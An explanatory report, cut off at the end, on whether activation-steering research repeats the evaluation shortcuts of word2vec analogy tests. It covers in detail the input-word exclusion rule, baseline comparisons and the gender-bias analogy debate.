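# Word-vector analogies and activation steering: were the same evaluation shortcuts and citation gaps repeated?

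## Background: word vectors, steering vectors and how claims about them are tested

Language programs represent words and texts as lists of numbers, called vectors. Twice in recent years, researchers have proposed that simple arithmetic on these vectors tracks meaning. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that adding and subtracting word vectors could complete analogies. For example, the vector for *king*, minus *man*, plus *woman*, lay close to *queen*. Large language models write text by predicting one word after another. Since 2023 other researchers have added vectors to these models' internal states to change what the models write, a method called activation steering. Both lines of work encouraged the view that concepts correspond to directions in a space of numbers.

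Later papers traced part of the analogy results to how the tests scored answers, mainly to a rule that barred the question's own words as answers. Work on steering may have repeated the mistakes made with word analogies. Its evaluations may not have tested the central claim, and researchers may have overlooked similar earlier work or never compared their methods with the older ones.

### Word embeddings, cosine similarity and offsets

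A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. A program learns it from the words that appear near that word in text. In their standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) trace the idea to linguists of the 1950s, who noticed that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. For example, someone who has never seen the word *ongchoi* but reads that it is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice can guess that it is a leafy green, because *spinach* appears in similar contexts.

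A program can apply the same reasoning by counting. One of the textbook's examples counts how often each word occurs near *pie*, *data* and *computer*. *Cherry* gets (442, 8, 2), *digital* gets (5, 1683, 1670) and *information* gets (5, 3982, 3325). Newer methods such as word2vec, the software behind the 2013 analogies, replace these counts with shorter vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers. Word2vec trains a classifier to predict whether one word is likely to occur near another, and keeps the classifier's internal weights as the embeddings. The individual numbers in such a vector have no clear interpretation, so anyone looking for meaning has to examine the whole vector.

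The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|) = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) / (√(a₁² + … + aₙ²) × √(b₁² + … + bₙ²))

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides out the vectors' lengths. Frequent words tend to have long vectors, so without this division they would look similar to everything. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With the counts above, the cosine is 0.018 for *information* and *cherry*, and 0.996 for *information* and *digital*.

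An offset is the difference between two vectors, such as *woman* − *man*. Subtraction removes what the two words share and leaves their differences. Suppose every word had only two numbers, with *man* at (1, 1), *woman* at (1, 4) and *king* at (5, 1). The offset *woman* − *man* is then (0, 3), and adding it to *king* gives (5, 4). In an analogy test, the answer is the word whose vector is nearest to this sum. Since any two words have an offset, the substantial claim is that many pairs of words in the same relation have roughly the same one.

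### The residual stream and steering vectors

A word embedding of this kind is fixed: *bank* has one vector, in a sentence about rivers and in a sentence about money. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, starts from fixed vectors too, one for each token (a word or a piece of a word), and then revises them in the light of the surrounding text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the revision as a running sum. At each position in the text, every layer of the network reads the current vector, computes something from it and from the vectors at earlier positions, and adds the result back in. After L layers the vector is

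h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_L

where e is the token's embedding and each o is what one layer added. This running sum is the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. At the end the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

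An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and position while it processes a text. A steering vector is a vector v that a researcher adds to the activations in order to change what the model writes:

h' = h + c·v

The number c sets the strength of the steering. A negative c pushes the activation in the opposite direction, and c = 0 leaves the model unchanged. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model's parameters stay fixed and the remaining layers process the shifted vector in place of the original. The added vector therefore acts much like one more layer output in the sum. It has a direct effect, because the term c·v is carried through the stream, and an indirect effect, because it changes what the later layers add. The direct effect grows in proportion to c, but the indirect effect may not, because the later layers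 are not linear as a whole and a very large shift may take the activation far from those that occurred in training.

The effect of steering depends on the vector's length, which cosine similarity ignores. Steering shifts the activation by a distance of |c| × |v|, so a strength of 5 gives a shift of 5 for a vector of length 1 and a shift of 100 for a vector of length 20. Some researchers rescale v to length 1, which makes strengths comparable within one layer of one model.

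Researchers most often obtain v by running the model on texts that show some property and on texts that do not, recording the activations, and subtracting the second average from the first. This resembles a word offset such as *woman* − *man*, but it compares two sets of texts instead of two words. Activation addition, the 2023 method, takes the difference between just two prompts, while contrastive activation addition averages over many paired examples.

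The short formula leaves many decisions open. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, the vector is the mean activation for one class of test items minus the mean for the rest, rescaled to length 1. The researchers record the activations where the model begins its answer, and they add c·v at layer 40, halfway through the network, at every token position. The model always chooses the most probable next token, so random sampling doesn't affect comparisons between strengths. The run with c = 0 serves as a control for drift unrelated to steering. Changing the layer, the positions or the contrasting texts would give a different vector or a different effect.

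### The linear representation hypothesis and three claims within it

The usual justification for steering is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in their activation space. Vectors that differ only in length, such as v, 2v and 10v, have the same direction. If some direction represented positive sentiment, the activations for a cheerful review would lie further along it than those for a gloomy one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which models represent all features this way, from a weak form, in which they represent some features this way.

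Steering researchers connect the hypothesis with the older work on words. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) presents the linear encoding of sentiment, truthfulness or political ideology as a parallel to earlier findings in word embeddings. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues go further and list the *king* − *man* + *woman* example as early evidence for the hypothesis, on which they say steering depends. When later researchers use the analogies as evidence for the hypothesis, any weakness in the analogy tests also weakens their case, but only partly, because the hypothesis has other evidence.

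In its informal version the hypothesis runs together at least three claims:

- Reading: how far an activation lies along a direction v indicates whether, or how strongly, a concept is present.
- Steering: adding v to the activations changes the model's behaviour in the way the concept's name suggests.
- Identity: v is the concept and nothing else, so that adding it changes that concept and leaves the rest alone.

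The standard tool for testing the reading claim is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns weights w and a threshold b from examples and classifies the concept as present when w · h + b is above zero. High accuracy on new examples supports the claim, but a probe can learn the task from its training examples instead of revealing something already present in the activations. To address this, Lee and colleagues point to the control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. In a control task, the same kind of probe has to learn arbitrary labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels provides little evidence about the model.

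Even sound evidence that information can be read from a direction does not establish that the direction can be used to steer the model. A speedometer needle follows the speed of the car, but pushing the needle does not make the car go faster. *Representation Without Control* (2026) similarly argues that a direction in a language model may carry readable information that plays no causal part in the output. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and criticize the literature for often conflating the two.

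Almost any vector will change what a model writes if its strength is high enough, so a change in the output is weak evidence by itself. To support a steering claim, a test has to show the particular change that the concept predicts and compare it with the effect of, for example, a random vector of the same length. Even then, the result would not establish that the model uses the direction in its ordinary operation, because adding the vector may produce activations that no normal text would.

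The identity claim is the most demanding, and authors seldom state it explicitly. They tend to imply it through the name they give a vector, such as calling a difference of averages "the honesty vector". *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) lists the direct link between the intervention and an interpretable concept direction as one of the attractions of single-vector steering, but that link is what needs to be shown. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, state the appropriate standard, which is that a well-formed concept vector shifts the output toward the desired concept and preserves behaviour in unrelated dimensions. Testing this requires measuring the unrelated dimensions as well.

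One reason to expect difficulty is that subtraction keeps every difference between the two sides of a pair, wanted or unwanted. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of accidental differences that vary from pair to pair, but not of those that recur in every pair. If the honest reply in every pair happened to be "yes", the resulting vector would separate "yes" from "no" as much as honesty from dishonesty. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a related general account, in which the directions that researchers read and steer with reflect the model's distribution over answers, and behave like concepts when the researchers' labels happen to match those answers.

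The other reason is geometrical. If two directions have length 1, a push of strength c along one moves the activation by c times their cosine along the other. This side effect is zero only when the directions are at right angles, and a space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the simplest case, three independent concepts in a plane. Among any three lines through one point of a plane, at least two are 60 degrees or less apart. The corresponding directions have a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value, so steering along either one shifts the activation along the other by at least half as much. Real models have thousands of dimensions, which eases the problem but does not remove it if, as many researchers suppose, models represent more features than they have dimensions.

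*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also divides linearity into three claims. Two are the reading and steering claims. The third, in place of the identity claim, is that whole activations are additive mixtures of concept directions, which could be true even if a given steering vector blended several concepts.

The three claims can also be made about word vectors. For the offset *woman* − *man*, they are that a word's position along it indicates the word's gender, that adding it to *king* leads to *queen*, and that it encodes only gender.

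### Two questions for every case

The same two questions apply to every case from both periods: did the evaluation test the claim, and did the authors cite earlier work and compare their results with it? A paper can do well on either question and badly on the other.

An evaluation shortcut is a choice in scoring or selection that improves a result without testing the claim drawn from it. The term doesn't imply bad faith, and authors may disclose the choice. Whether a choice is a shortcut depends on the claim. Excluding an analogy question's own words from the possible answers is reasonable if the task is to suggest a new word. But if the claim is that *king* − *man* + *woman* lands on *queen*, the exclusion is a shortcut because it removes words that might be closer to the result than *queen* is.

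Steering evaluations allow shortcuts of their own. A researcher who tries 40 layers at 10 strengths has 400 results to choose from, and the best will look good partly by luck unless new examples confirm it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* splits its 100 items into halves for training and testing, which guards against part of this. Hand-picked text samples can also make steering look better than it is, though less visibly, and so can a score that counts words on the desired topic without checking that the text still makes sense. A comparison with only the unsteered model omits the obvious baseline, which is to ask for the change in the prompt. A steering result must beat this simpler method before it supports the claim. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers who claim linear representation name the model, layer, feature and dataset, and say whether the claim concerns formation or use.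 These details make most shortcuts easier to see.

In this report, a predecessor is any earlier work that performed the same operation, made the same claim or published an objection that still applies. Failing to cite a predecessor is more serious if the earlier work was very similar and the authors could easily have found it.

A paper may also cite an older method without comparing it with the new one in experiments. The reader then learns that the older method exists, but not which of the two works better. Sometimes the omission is justified, for instance when the older method needs a different kind of model.

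Finally, a paper may cite its predecessor properly, but later papers may drop the predecessor and cite only the newer paper, until the newer paper looks like the origin of the idea. This is not a fault in the newer paper, and readers can detect it only by checking the reference lists of the papers that came after.

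## The word2vec analogy test and the excluded input words

The analogy test took its best-known form in 2013, when researchers at Google published the methods behind word2vec. Until then most papers had judged word vectors by printing a few words next to their nearest neighbours and leaving the reader to decide whether the lists made sense. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, wanted a harder check. They took up a finding that Mikolov had published with Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig, and built thousands of questions on it. Each has the form "a is to a∗ as b is to what?", for example "*big* is to *biggest* as *small* is to what?" To answer one, a program adds the offset a∗ − a to b and picks the word x whose vector has the highest cosine with the sum:

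answer = argmax cos(x, a∗ − a + b)

Here argmax means the x that maximizes the expression after it. In the famous example, a is *man*, a∗ is *woman*, b is *king*, and the right answer, b∗, is *queen*.

### The Google set and its first scores

The set contains 19,544 questions, 8,869 of them semantic and 10,675 syntactic. Later researchers usually call it the Google set. The five semantic relations include countries and their currencies, cities and their states, and male and female terms such as *brother* and *sister*. The nine syntactic relations include plurals, past tenses and comparatives. Mikolov and colleagues listed word pairs by hand and then combined them into questions, so the set covers far fewer separate facts than questions. For example, 68 American cities with their states gave about 2,500 questions.

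The test set is also unevenly divided among categories. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, counted 4,524 questions on the capitals of the world and 506 on gender. World capitals therefore affect overall accuracy about nine times as much as pairs like *king* and *queen*.

An answer counted as correct only if the nearest word was exactly the listed word, so a synonym counted as a mistake. The vocabulary held up to a million words, so guessing would score close to zero. The best vectors, which had 1,000 numbers each and were trained on six billion words, scored 65.6%. Vectors that other groups had published earlier scored between 2% and 12%, but they were trained on far less text. A fairer comparison in the same paper used the same text and vector size for each method. The new skip-gram method got 55% of the semantic and 59% of the syntactic questions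 right, compared with 9% and 36% for an older recurrent network. The paper also includes examples of failures, such as *plutonium* where the correct answer was the chemical symbol for uranium.

A second paper, *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), followed within the year. It reported 47% to 61% accuracy on the same questions for smaller vectors, and 72% on a new set of 3,218 analogies that included phrases, for example matching cities to their ice hockey teams.

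Both papers state the exclusion rule in a parenthesis. The first has "we discard the input question words during this search", and the second has nearly the same words. Their introductions make the general claim without mentioning the rule. In the first, *King* − *Man* + *Woman* gives a vector closest to that of *Queen*. In the second, *Madrid* − *Spain* + *France* is closer to *Paris* "than to any other word vector", which on a plain reading includes *France* and *Madrid*. The test therefore checked a weaker claim than the one readers were likely to remember.

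Mikolov and colleagues probably also excluded the input words from the second paper's table of vector sums, although they do not mention it. The four nearest entries to *Russian* + *river* are *Moscow*, *Volga River*, *upriver* and *Russia*, with neither input word among them. If two vectors have equal length and are no more than 90 degrees apart, each has a cosine of at least 0.71 with their sum, so it would be odd for four other entries all to be closer.

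### What barring three words does

Four made-up vectors show how the rule can decide the result:

- *man* = (1, 0, 0)
- *woman* = (1, 0, 0.3)
- *king* = (0, 1, 0)
- *queen* = (0.2, 1, 0.7)

The target, *king* − *man* + *woman*, is (0, 1, 0.3). Its cosine similarity is 0.958 with *king*, 0.937 with *queen*, 0.083 with *woman* and 0 with *man*. The nearest word is therefore *king*, and the test returns *queen* only if *king* is excluded.

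These vectors fit the idea of a common gender direction quite well. The offset *queen* − *king* is (0.2, 0, 0.7), and its cosine with *woman* − *man* is 0.96. But *woman* − *man* is less than half as long, so adding it to *king* stops well short of *queen*. Without the exclusion rule, the test can therefore fail either because the offset is too short or because it points the wrong way.

A correct answer with the exclusion rule is just as ambiguous. Suppose the vocabulary also contains *cabbage*, at (1, 0.2, 0). After the rule removes *man*, *woman* and *king*, only *queen* and *cabbage* remain, and *queen* scores higher, 0.937 to 0.188. *Queen* also scores higher if the program skips the offset and looks for the word nearest to *king* (0.808 to 0.196), or even if it subtracts the offset instead of adding it (0.612 to 0.188). A real vocabulary contains many more competing words, and how often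 these shortcuts succeed there has to be tested.

A rewriting of the formula by Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, makes it easier to see why b is so hard to beat. Mikolov and colleagues had rescaled all vectors to length 1. In that case the cosine of two words is just their dot product, and the length of the target is the same for every candidate, so the formula picks the x with the highest value of

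cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a∗)

The program looks for a word that is similar to b and to a∗ and unlike a. For the candidate x = b, the first term is 1, its maximum. The other two terms nearly cancel when a and a∗ are similar words, which they usually are.

The same algebra gives the condition under which the right answer would beat b without the rule's help. Subtracting b's score from that of b∗ leaves (b∗ − b) · (a∗ − a) − (1 − b∗ · b), and for vectors of length 1 the last bracket equals half the squared distance between b∗ and b. So b∗ beats b only if

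cos(b∗ − b, a∗ − a) > |b∗ − b| / (2 |a∗ − a|)

If the two offsets are equally long, the angle between them must be smaller than 60 degrees for *queen* to be nearer the sum than b is. Excluding the input words removes this requirement. Two random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart, so offsets 70 degrees apart would be far more alike than chance, but b would still be nearer the sum. The fact that b is usually nearest is evidence against the claim that the sum lands on *queen*, but the weaker claim that the offsets have something in common could still be true.

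### How much the scores fall without the rule

Linzen tested three sets of word2vec vectors on the Google analogy questions. He trained all three on web pages and Wikipedia, varying only how many neighbouring words counted as context. When any word could be the answer, the nearest word to a∗ − a + b was b in 93% of cases and a∗ in 5%, which left about 2% for all other words, including the correct ones. When the three input words were excluded, accuracy was 60% for the set with the middle context size.

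Two later papers repeated the comparison using GloVe, another widely used kind of word vector. Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, used the Google questions. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, used a broader question set called BATS.

| Source | Vectors | Questions | Accuracy, input words barred | Accuracy, input words allowed |
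|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linzen | word2vec | Google | 60% | about 2% at most |
| Schluter | GloVe, 50 numbers | Google | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| Schluter | GloVe, 100 numbers | Google | 63.2% | 33.5% |
| Schluter | GloVe, 300 numbers | Google | 71.9% | 19.4% |
| Rogers and colleagues | GloVe, 300 numbers | BATS | 26.1% | 6.0% |

The drop is large nearly everywhere, but its size depends on the vectors, and Linzen's near-zero result does not hold for GloVe on the same questions. The rule can also change which vectors look best. In Schluter's figures, the longest vectors lead the shortest by 26 points when the input words are excluded but trail them by 11 when the input words are allowed. When an input word came out as the answer, it was nearly always b, the word paired with the right answer.

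One set of figures from Rogers and colleagues supports the method. When they counted how often the right word was among the three nearest to the target, allowing the input words lowered the rate only slightly, from 38.8% to 34.0%. For inflections such as plurals and past tenses, with the input words allowed, the right word came first in only 10.5% of cases but was among the first three in 72.2%, often just behind b. One would expect this if the offset moved the target a short way in the right direction, but also if b∗ were simply b's neighbour.

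Linzen acknowledges in a footnote that a person who understands the task would also rule out the three input words, since nobody answers "man is to woman as king is to king". He replies that building this heuristic into the program may well improve its answers, but makes its success weaker evidence about the geometry of the vectors. The difference between a useful answer and evidence about geometry also matters for analogies offered as evidence of gender bias, where the excluded word may be the unbiased answer.

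Excluding the input words can also lower the method's score. Rogers and colleagues give the example "*snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to what?" The right answer is *white*, which the program cannot give because it is an input word. In BATS, this affects questions about colours, national languages, and animals' young and shelters.

### Getting the right answer without the offset

If the correct answers depend on the offset, removing it should sharply lower the score. Linzen tested this with a series of rules, each of which picks the x that maximizes some expression.

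| Linzen's name | Expression to maximize | Barred words |
|---|---|---|
| VANILLA | cos(x, a∗ − a + b) | none |
| ADD | cos(x, a∗ − a + b) | a, a∗, b |
| ONLY-B | cos(x, b) | a, a∗, b |
| IGNORE-A | cos(x, a∗ + b) | a, a∗, b |
| ADD-OPPOSITE | cos(x, −(a∗ − a) + b) | a, a∗, b |
| MULTIPLY | cos(x, a∗) cos(x, b) / cos(x, a) | a, a∗, b |
| REVERSE (ADD) | cos(x, a − a∗ + b∗), where the right answer is b | a, a∗, b∗ |
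| REVERSE (ONLY-B) | cos(x, b∗), where the right answer is b | a, a∗, b∗ |

ADD is the standard method. ONLY-B ignores the first pair and returns b's nearest neighbour. IGNORE-A uses a∗ but doesn't subtract a, so it doesn't use an offset either. ADD-OPPOSITE moves from b in the opposite direction to ADD.

The most striking result was for plurals, where ONLY-B scored 70% accuracy because the nearest neighbour of a singular noun is usually its plural. Even ADD-OPPOSITE scored 45%. A high score on plurals is therefore poor evidence that the vectors contain a plural direction.

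Plurals were an extreme case, however. ADD beat the baselines in every category, but by widely varying margins, and the baselines did poorly on superlatives. Over the whole set, ADD scored 60% with the middle set of vectors, 36 points more than ONLY-B and 29 more than IGNORE-A, so about half of the standard score was available without any offset. The vectors with the narrowest context window had the lowest accuracy of the three sets, 53%, but the largest margins over the two baselines, 42 and 41 points. A researcher who compared the three sets on accuracy alone would therefore have ranked the one with the most evidence of consistent offsets last.

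The reversed questions test consistency in another way. "*Debug* is to *debugging* as *scream* is to what?" becomes "*debugging* is to *debug* as *screaming* is to what?" Only the sign of the offset changes, so if accuracy measured the offset, reversal should make no difference. But accuracy fell in most categories, by 11 points on average. For American cities it dropped from 69% to 17%, which can be explained by many cities belonging to the same state, so that their offsets cannot all be equal. But accuracy on well-known capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, and there each country has one capital. Across the categories, the change in ADD after reversal had a correlation of 0.72 with the change in ONLY-B, although ONLY-B doesn't use the offset. Linzen concludes that the test measures both whether the offsets agree and whether b∗ is near b.

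He recommended that future studies report ONLY-B, and possibly IGNORE-A, next to the standard score. Finley, Farmer and Pakhomov (2017), in *What Analogies Reveal about Word Vectors and their Compositionality*, made a similar comparison on 152,251 questions pooled from four test sets. They used the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right word comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. Their baseline was the right word's reciprocal rank among the neighbours of a∗ or of b, whichever was higher. This baseline is generous because choosing between the two requires knowing the answer. The offset method still improved on it by 0.42 for named entities such as countries and capitals and by 0.35 for inflections. For the meanings of ordinary words, it brought no gain on average. The exception was pairs that differ in gender, which include the example that made the method famous.

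### Similarities multiplied and offsets compared directly

Levy and Goldberg used their three similarities to find out why the additive rule sometimes fails. They tested the question "*London* is to *England* as *Baghdad* is to what?" on count-based vectors, in which each number reflects how strongly a word is associated with one neighbouring word. The program answered *Mosul*, a large Iraqi city. The similarities of *Mosul* to *England*, *London* and *Baghdad* gave 0.031 − 0.031 + 0.244 = 0.244, and those of *Iraq* gave 0.049 − 0.038 + 0.206 = 0.217. As expected of a country, *Iraq* was more similar to *England* than *Mosul* was, but both similarities were tiny, and *Mosul*'s greater similarity to *Baghdad* outweighed the difference.

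Multiplication lets small similarities count in proportion. The new rule picks the x with the highest value of

cos(x, b) cos(x, a∗) / (cos(x, a) + 0.001)

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. *Iraq* now wins by 0.259 to 0.236. On the Google set the rule raised the score of word2vec vectors from 62.7% to 66.7%, and that of the count vectors from 45.1% to 68.2%.

These results weaken the link between the test and offsets in two ways. The rule with the higher score doesn't add an offset, so a good score is not specifically evidence of parallel offsets. The count vectors also did about as well as the neural ones, which led Levy and Goldberg to conclude that neural training preserves patterns already in the word counts rather than discovering new ones. This second result also supports the analogies, since it suggests that they reflect regularities in the text rather than an accident of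 word2vec.

If the claim is that pairs in the same relation have parallel offsets, the most literal test is to compare the offsets. Levy and Goldberg tried this as well, with a rule that picks the x for which x − b points most nearly in the same direction as a∗ − a:

argmax cos(x − b, a∗ − a)

The direction-only rule answered 14.5% of the Google questions and 9.3% of an earlier set of 8,000 grammatical questions from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig. Levy and Goldberg attribute these low scores to the rule placing no limit on distance. Given *man*, *woman* and *king*, it finds feminine words, but not necessarily royal ones.

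On a third test, a task from the 2012 SemEval competition, the same rule scored 44.8% and addition scored 38.5%. The program is given a short list of pairs of related words and ranks them by how well they exemplify a relation. It doesn't search the vocabulary, so the exclusion rule plays no part. I take this as better evidence for shared directions than the Google scores, but it supports only the modest claim that direction carries some information about a relation once something else has narrowed the choice.

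The paper by Mikolov, Yih and Zweig used the direction rule for the SemEval task and the additive rule for the grammatical questions but did not mention the switch, so a reader would have assumed that one method had produced both results. Levy and Goldberg worked out the switch from their own trials and confirmed it by writing to the authors.

### The BATS set and the distance to the answer

The Google set covers only 14 relations, which turned out to be fairly easy. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka published the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS) in 2016. It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which Rogers and colleagues turned into 98,000 questions. Ten relations are inflections (*student*, *students*), ten are derivations (*home*, *homeless*), ten are dictionary relations such as synonyms and opposites, and ten concern facts about the world.

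With the input words excluded as answers, the GloVe vectors got 59.5% of the inflections right, 26.3% of the factual questions, 10.2% of the dictionary relations and 8.2% of the derivations. The paper's text prints three of these figures as 0.59%, 0.26% and 0.08%, but the tables in its appendix make clear that these are proportions with a percent sign added by mistake. The Association for Computational Linguistics page *Bigger analogy test set (State of the art)* lists results for three kinds of vectors, and all three show the same pattern, with scores between 44% and 61% on inflections and near 10% on derivations and dictionary relations.

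Rogers and colleagues then sorted the questions by how similar b and b∗ are.

| Cosine of b and b∗ | Accuracy, GloVe | Accuracy, word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 56.2% | 57.8% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 85.5% | 83.5% |

The method works when the answer is close to b and almost never works when it is far away. Rogers and colleagues infer that an analogy score mainly reflects whether the test happens to use relations whose words are neighbours in a given space. No space can do well on every relation this way, because each word is related to a great many others, and they cannot all be its nearest neighbours.

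The table alone doesn't show that the offset has no effect, because inflected forms are close together and quite possibly also have more regular offsets, and either could explain the results. A smaller example separates these explanations. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from *marry* to *remarry* using ten other verb pairs, such as *tell* and *retell*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* is the same every time, so any difference in the answers must come from the offsets. Only *apply* and *reapply* led to *remarry*. The others led to *fiancée*, *betrothed*, *eloped*, *marries* or *marrying*, often by a very small margin. The example covers only one verb and ten pairs, but it is direct evidence that the offsets for a simple and regular prefix differ enough to change the answer.

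Vectors can contain the relevant information even when the offset method scores low. Rogers and colleagues also tested LRCos, a 2016 method that learns from many examples what the answers to one kind of question have in common (for example, that they are words for women), then looks for the word of that kind nearest to b. It scored 44.3% on BATS, against 26.1% for the offset, and allowing the input words as answers made almost no difference (44.7%). Mikolov and colleagues had seen a hint of this in 2013, when averaging the offsets of ten pairs instead of using one raised the accuracy of their best models by about 10 points. Of the three claims about directions, the reading claim holds up better here than the steering claim, because a classifier can often identify feminine words even where adding one pair's offset fails to produce the right one. But LRCos also did much worse when the answer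 was far from b.

### Normalised vectors and two-dimensional plots

Schluter objected to two further habits. One is rescaling all vectors to length 1 before the test. The 300-number GloVe vectors have an average length of almost 5, and she argues that rescaling discards some of the information they gained in training. Without rescaling, accuracy on the Google set fell from 71.9% to 65.3% for these vectors and from 46.2% to 20.6% for the 50-number ones. This objection seems weaker than the one about the exclusion rule. When Schluter allowed the input words as answers, leaving the 300-number vectors unscaled raised the score from 19.4% to 25.9%. There is also a reason to rescale, since a vector's length depends partly on how frequent its word is. But papers should report rescaling, because it can more than double a score.

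She also doubts that there is any reason to expect parallel offsets. Training places words that occur in similar contexts close together, so *Dane* ends up near *Frenchman*, and *Danish* near *French*. Swapping the vectors of *Dane* and *Frenchman* would leave these groups as tight as before but break the analogy between nationals and their languages. This shows that good similarity scores do not guarantee good analogies, but not that training positions words within a group at random. *Dane* and *Danish* presumably share contexts, such as mentions of Copenhagen, that *Frenchman* lacks. Levy and Goldberg's count vectors recover two thirds of the Google set, which suggests that such shared contexts are common.

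The other habit is to illustrate analogies with a two-dimensional plot. Mikolov and colleagues plotted countries and their capitals, using principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce each vector from 1,000 numbers to two. PCA finds the directions along which the points vary most and uses them as axes. According to their caption, the figure illustrates the model's ability to organize concepts and learn the relationships between them without being told what a capital is.

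Schluter points out that the result depends on which words the PCA includes. If it runs on the whole vocabulary, the two axes reflect what varies most among all words, and parallel offsets would show up only by luck. If it runs only on the two groups being compared, roughly parallel lines are almost guaranteed. For example, if countries form one cluster and capitals another, the greatest variation lies between the clusters, so the plot puts countries on one side and capitals on the other. Every line from a country to a capital then crosses the gap in much the same direction, even a line from France to Tokyo. The lines are evidence of a relation between particular countries and their own capitals only if they are more nearly parallel than lines drawn after shuffling the capitals. Other researchers later made this comparison with the vectors themselves.

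## Analogies as evidence of gender bias in word vectors

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) put the analogies to a second use, as evidence that word vectors contain social stereotypes. They examined word2vec vectors trained on Google News and worried about how programs might use them. For example, a search engine that used such vectors to rank the web pages of computer science students could place John's page above Mary's because *computer programmer* lies closer to male names. They also proposed repairing the vectors by removing a gender direction. Later researchers criticized both the analogies and the repair, though they agreed that the bias exists.

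### Two ways to find an analogy

The example in Bolukbasi and colleagues' title comes from the standard test, as Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) later pointed out in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*. The program receives *man*, *computer programmer* and *woman* and may not return any of the three, so it could not return *computer programmer*. Bolukbasi and colleagues mention this restriction in an appendix.

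Most of the paper's analogies come from a different search. It starts with only two words, *she* and *he*, and looks for pairs x and y that differ in the same direction:

score(x, y) = cos(she − he, x − y) if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

The method takes no profession as input, so nobody can influence the result by choosing one. The score compares only directions, like a rule that Levy and Goldberg had tried, but a limit on the distance between x and y keeps them related. For vectors of length 1, this limit allows an angle of up to 60 degrees between them.

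The search produced *sewing*–*carpentry* and *nurse*–*surgeon* as well as *queen*–*king*. Ten American crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. Seventy-two pairs received at least five votes as appropriate to gender, and 29 pairs (19%) received at least five votes as stereotyped.

This search also cannot return some answers. If x and y are the same word, x − y is zero, which has no direction, so *doctor*–*doctor* scores 0 and ranks last. The 19% is therefore a share of pairs of different words and doesn't measure how many professions the vectors treat alike. The search also covered only 26,377 words, filtered from the 50,000 most frequent. *Computer programmer* ranks 57,255th by frequency, so the search could not have found the analogy in the paper's title.

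### Allowing *doctor* as an answer

Nissim and colleagues changed the code so that it could return the input words, and ran it on the same Google News vectors. They tested the additive rule, Levy and Goldberg's multiplicative rule and the pair search, with x fixed in advance. For the pair search, they also removed the vocabulary limit.

| Question | Method | Original code | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
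| *man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to what? | addition | *gynecologist* | *doctor* |
| *he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to what? | addition | *nurse* | *doctor* |
| *man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to what? | addition | *homemaker* | *computer programmer* |
| *man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to what? | pair search | *midwife* | *gynecologist* |
| *he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to what? | pair search | *nurse* | *nurse* |
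| *man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to what? | pair search | no answer | *schoolteacher* |

The multiplicative rule gave the same answers as addition. The pair search still did not return *doctor*, because of the zero score, until Nissim and colleagues lowered the distance limit to 0.5 or less.

Nissim and colleagues argue that it is unfair to call the vectors biased for not returning *doctor* when the code forbids that answer. This seems right, but the answers from the changed code are not evidence of fairness either. Linzen had found that the word nearest to the sum is usually b, which here is the profession. The changed code also completes "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to what?" with *king*, and that does not show that the vectors ignore the difference between kings and queens. Neither version of the question measures bias, because the code can never return *doctor* with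 the exclusion rule, and without it the code returns *doctor* almost regardless of what the vectors contain about gender.

Their second criticism is that researchers usually ask what *woman* is to *doctor*, seldom ask the reverse, and rarely state in advance what an unbiased answer would be. The answers also depend on the exact word used. In an earlier version of the paper, Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019) replaced *computer programmer* with *programmer*, and *homemaker* dropped to 165th place.

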